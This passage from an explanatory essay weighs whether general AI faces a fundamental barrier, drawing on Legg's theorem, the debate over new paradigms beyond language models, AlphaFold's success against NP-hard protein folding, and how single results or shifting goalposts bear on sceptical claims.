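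Legg also described one fixed, short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth digit a computer can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The predictor tries all short programs and follows the first one that agrees with the data. So the only sequences that demand a complex predictor are those practically impossible to compute. If the patterns in ordinary life come from processes that a computer could run in a reasonable time, Legg's theorem doesn't rule out a short program that learns them.

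This predictor is impractical. After 100 digits it has to run about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs for 2.5 × 10³⁰ steps each, which would take our billion-step computer some 10⁴⁴ years. Any serious barrier would therefore have to come from the time or data that learning takes. Legg's theorem can't establish such a barrier because it allows unlimited amounts of both. Real learners save time with an inductive bias that suits their data. Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program of about 600 lines, can train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. The code specifies how the model learns, and nearly all the information in the trained model comes from the text.

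It may also be impossible to confirm a breakthrough by proof. Legg proved that beyond some value of n, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, even though such predictors exist. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor does this for n equal to a million, then prints that predictor. The program needs only a fixed amount of code and about 20 bits to record the number. But the predictor has a complexity of about a million bits, so a short program would have generated something that no short program can generate. The search must therefore fail. Legg estimated that the limit is reached when n is around 1,000, and expected work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental.

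### Does general AI need a new paradigm?

The debate is now about language models. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander's 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the views of two sceptics. LeCun thinks the first general AI may come from deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), but not from language models. Marcus expects it to come from deep learning combined with something else. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus names neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to older methods such as explicit rules, and predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

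Others think several pieces are missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six: planning at several levels of detail, learning continually, learning from video, learning from less data, generalizing, and being reliable. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That is hard to reconcile with METR's measurements. METR found that the length of task models complete half the time doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and faster after that. On learning from less data, a participant in a 2025 dialogue cites the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train models on about as much language as a child hears. With some design changes and repeated passes over the data, these models reached roughly the level of GPT-2.

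*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a dialogue between two writers on AI risk. One of them, Tsvi, argues that a strong mind needs "a bunch of algorithmic ideas", that evolution found them through an immensely rich search, and that people have few of them so far. An audience member compared the search for these ideas to a game of whack-a-mole. Whenever a sceptic names a shortcoming, an optimist can suggest a remedy, but after enough rounds the optimist should expect shortcomings that nobody has named yet.

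Abram, Tsvi's opponent, replied that researchers who fail to overcome an obstacle can always try again. They also don't have to overcome every obstacle themselves if AI becomes good enough at research to take over. He pointed out that developers had already changed course twice when a method reached its limits. In 2022 they began training chatbots on human judgements of their answers, and in 2024 they began rewarding models for reasoning that led to verifiably correct answers.

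Unknown shortcomings are a good reason to distrust precise forecasts. For the question of a barrier, it matters whether researchers would eventually run out of shortcomings to fix. The work doubles with every round if each remedy exposes two new problems that are just as serious, but the list gets shorter if remedies also solve problems nobody had noticed. There is not yet a good count of how many problems remedies expose and solve.

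In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. He expected reinforcement learning to work only where answers are easy to check, and models to fail when moved away from the tasks they had trained on. Yet he thought that few important insights remained to be found, and guessed that finding them would take 5 to 15 years. He also wrote that if AI "solved" mathematics, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold.

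AI has come much closer to solving mathematics than most people expected in 2025. Models have saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier, and one model has produced hundreds of new manuscripts. Results outside mathematics are more mixed. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, which fits Ruthenis's prediction about tasks that are hard to check.

### How long would a new paradigm take?

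Alexander asks how far away AGI would be if the sceptics are right about language models. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. One common version gives the probability of waiting more than another t years as

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010. The 25% and 50% columns match his figures, and the 75% column follows from the same formula.

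| Size of the advance needed | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to put AGI in the distant future. He expects a new paradigm to catch up quickly, because much of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building up computing power that the companies already have. He thinks that if language models stopped improving, the companies would spend a few months trying the alternatives they have in reserve and then carry on from the same point. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* adds that a training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime now costs roughly $200,000, so many groups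 can afford to experiment.

The formula is a crude guide. It leaves the sceptic a one-in-four chance that the next advance as big as the transformer will take more than 27 years. It also doesn't estimate whether such an advance would be enough for AGI, only when it will arrive. If AGI needs two such advances, and the second depends on the first, the wait will be longer. Alexander's argument works against people who use "a new paradigm" to mean "never", but he assumes that the next paradigm will continue the trend.

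Some Astral Codex Ten readers thought the missing piece was continual learning. Today's models mostly stop learning when their developers release them, whereas a new employee keeps learning on the job. One reader argued that a system trained to imitate people can't later become a continual learner and must learn that way from the start. Another suspected that the obstacle was mostly practical, since companies replace their models every few months and each customer's copy would have to start again. A third calculated that an agent that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in five or ten. None of them had measured how the resources needed for continual learning grow, and without that measurement this gap isn't evidence for a barrier.

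If LeCun or Marcus is right about language models, and a different design succeeds, the claim that every machine faces a barrier is false.

### What AlphaFold refuted

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem that scales badly, and wrote that some important cases are exponentially difficult. If each of the 198 bond angles in a chain of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁹⁸, or about 3 × 10⁹⁴, possible shapes. In 1998 computer scientists proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard even in a simplified model that treats the amino acids as beads on a grid.

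Since the 1990s researchers have held a regular competition in which programs predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. It had learned from about 170,000 known structures, and it compared each protein with related proteins from other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution, for example, are probably close together in the folded shape. AlphaFold 2 did not search through the possible shapes or simulate the physics of folding.

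AlphaFold 2 succeeded because natural proteins are not typical of all possible amino acid chains. Most of them have to fold reliably into a useful shape or the organism suffers. Small mutations also usually have to leave that shape roughly intact. If each one scrambled it, as changing one letter of a message scrambles the output of a good cipher, evolution could not have improved proteins step by step, and AlphaFold 2 could not have learned to predict their shapes.

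AlphaFold 2's success showed that computers can solve the cases we care about even when a problem is exponentially hard in general. It did not contradict the NP-hardness proof, since someone could still design artificial chains that AlphaFold would predict incorrectly. Much of biology also remained unsolved. AlphaFold 2 was much better at predicting single proteins than groups of proteins that bind together, and it gave little information about how a protein moves or how a single mutation affects it. Later versions extended the method to groups and to other molecules, with less consistent accuracy.

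AlphaFold also didn't refute Naam's main argument. He had already said that approximations make chemistry more manageable, and his calculation about AIs that design smarter AIs depends on a separate guess about how hard minds are to design. AlphaFold only predicts protein structures. Its success shows that one badly scaling problem had a shortcut, but a claim about general AI concerns how much effort it takes to find shortcuts for thousands of unrelated problems.

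It doesn't settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson either. AlphaFold used attention, the central idea of the transformer, but its developers found that many components contributed to its accuracy, and biologists took half a century to collect the training data.

### What one result can prove

Two sceptical claims sound alike but differ in their logic:

- There is some task that no machine can do.
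- For every machine we could afford to build, there is some task that it can't do.

One success is enough to refute the first claim, provided that the sceptic has named the task. The second claim could still be true after any number of successes. For example, a hundred programs could each do a different one of a hundred tasks perfectly and fail at the rest, so that machines could do every task but no single machine would be general. To refute the second claim, a single system that is practical to build and run would have to do the whole range of tasks.

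The resources needed to master new kinds of task raise the same problem. Suppose each kind takes one unit to master. Ten kinds then take 10 units, and a thousand take 1,000. If the first kind takes one unit but each later kind takes 1% more than the one before, ten take about 10.5 units, but a thousand take about 2.1 million. We can't tell these cases apart from a single success, however impressive.

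A single failure proves even less. It shows that one system is not general, but another design or a larger budget might succeed. Language models scored close to zero on the first ARC-AGI test for years, and sceptics who took this for a permanent limit were wrong about that test.

One result can still be evidence without being proof. Suppose a sceptic's theory gives a system a 10% chance of passing some new test, while an optimist's gives it 50%. If the system passes, someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should now favour the optimist's by five to one. If it fails, they should favour the sceptic's, but only by 1.8 to one, because the optimist's theory also gave failure a 50% chance. These numbers depend on both sides having stated their predictions before the test.

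A proof that P = NP would undermine every barrier argument based on NP-hardness, including the Ingenia theorem, but the polynomial-time algorithm could still be too slow to use. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that would find solutions to NP problems in polynomial time if P = NP. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, and checks whatever they produce. But if the fast program is 1,000 bits long, it gets only about one step in every 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

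Even if a proof of P = NP gave us a practical algorithm, it would help only with problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It could find a short proof of a theorem, but nobody has written a quick and reliable check for good advice to a grieving friend. In a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Aaronson says that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

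A proof that P ≠ NP would change the debate less, because nearly everyone on both sides already assumes it. The proof would still be about worst cases, and the limits it established would apply to people as well as machines.

Only a machine that does most of what people do, including unfamiliar tasks, at a price someone can pay could settle most of the argument. It would show that there is no barrier below human level, but not whether there is one above it.

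### Moving the goalposts

Optimists complain that whenever a machine does something sceptics said required real intelligence, the sceptics decide that it didn't require intelligence after all. In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, someone asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, and his answer included AI solving software engineering. A critic said that this amounted to waiting until AGI had practically arrived, and that he should have named some intermediate steps.

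Another participant defended him, noting that people have often been wrong about which tasks need general intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter, for example, once expected that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue could only play chess. People who stopped using chess as a test after 1997 had therefore learned that chess doesn't require general intelligence. The defender accepted the awkward consequence that we may not be able to tell that AGI is close until the last moment.

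This defence is reasonable up to a point. But if a sceptic's theory predicted failure at chess, the theory was wrong, and its next prediction deserves less trust even if the new test is better. A sceptic who had always claimed that the resources required rise as tasks become more varied has not changed the test, because one success at chess would never have refuted that claim.

Optimists can also shift the standard for AGI, lowering it until existing systems meet it. One Astral Codex Ten reader thought the term was becoming less useful because current systems were already near the low end of what it could mean. Another doubted that the threshold matters, since a machine that replaced most office workers would transform society even if it never wrote a convincing sequel to *The Lord of the Rings*. That may be right about the consequences, but such a machine could still leave open whether the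 last few abilities are much harder to achieve than the rest.

Writing predictions down helps, but less than one might hope. According to the review of the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate, extracting clear predictions from its 700 pages was painful. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scored the predictions she had published that January. By early March, her forecast for METR's time horizon already looked too cautious. She had also predicted that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She later decided that AI had proved her wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

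Marcus has committed to fixed criteria in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks in 2024, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. At the start of 2026, Marcus wrote that no system had done more than four, and perhaps none had done any. The bet is a fair test of his forecast. To make it also test for a barrier, they would have to record the resources the first system to do each task needed, and whether the same system could do the next task with fewer.
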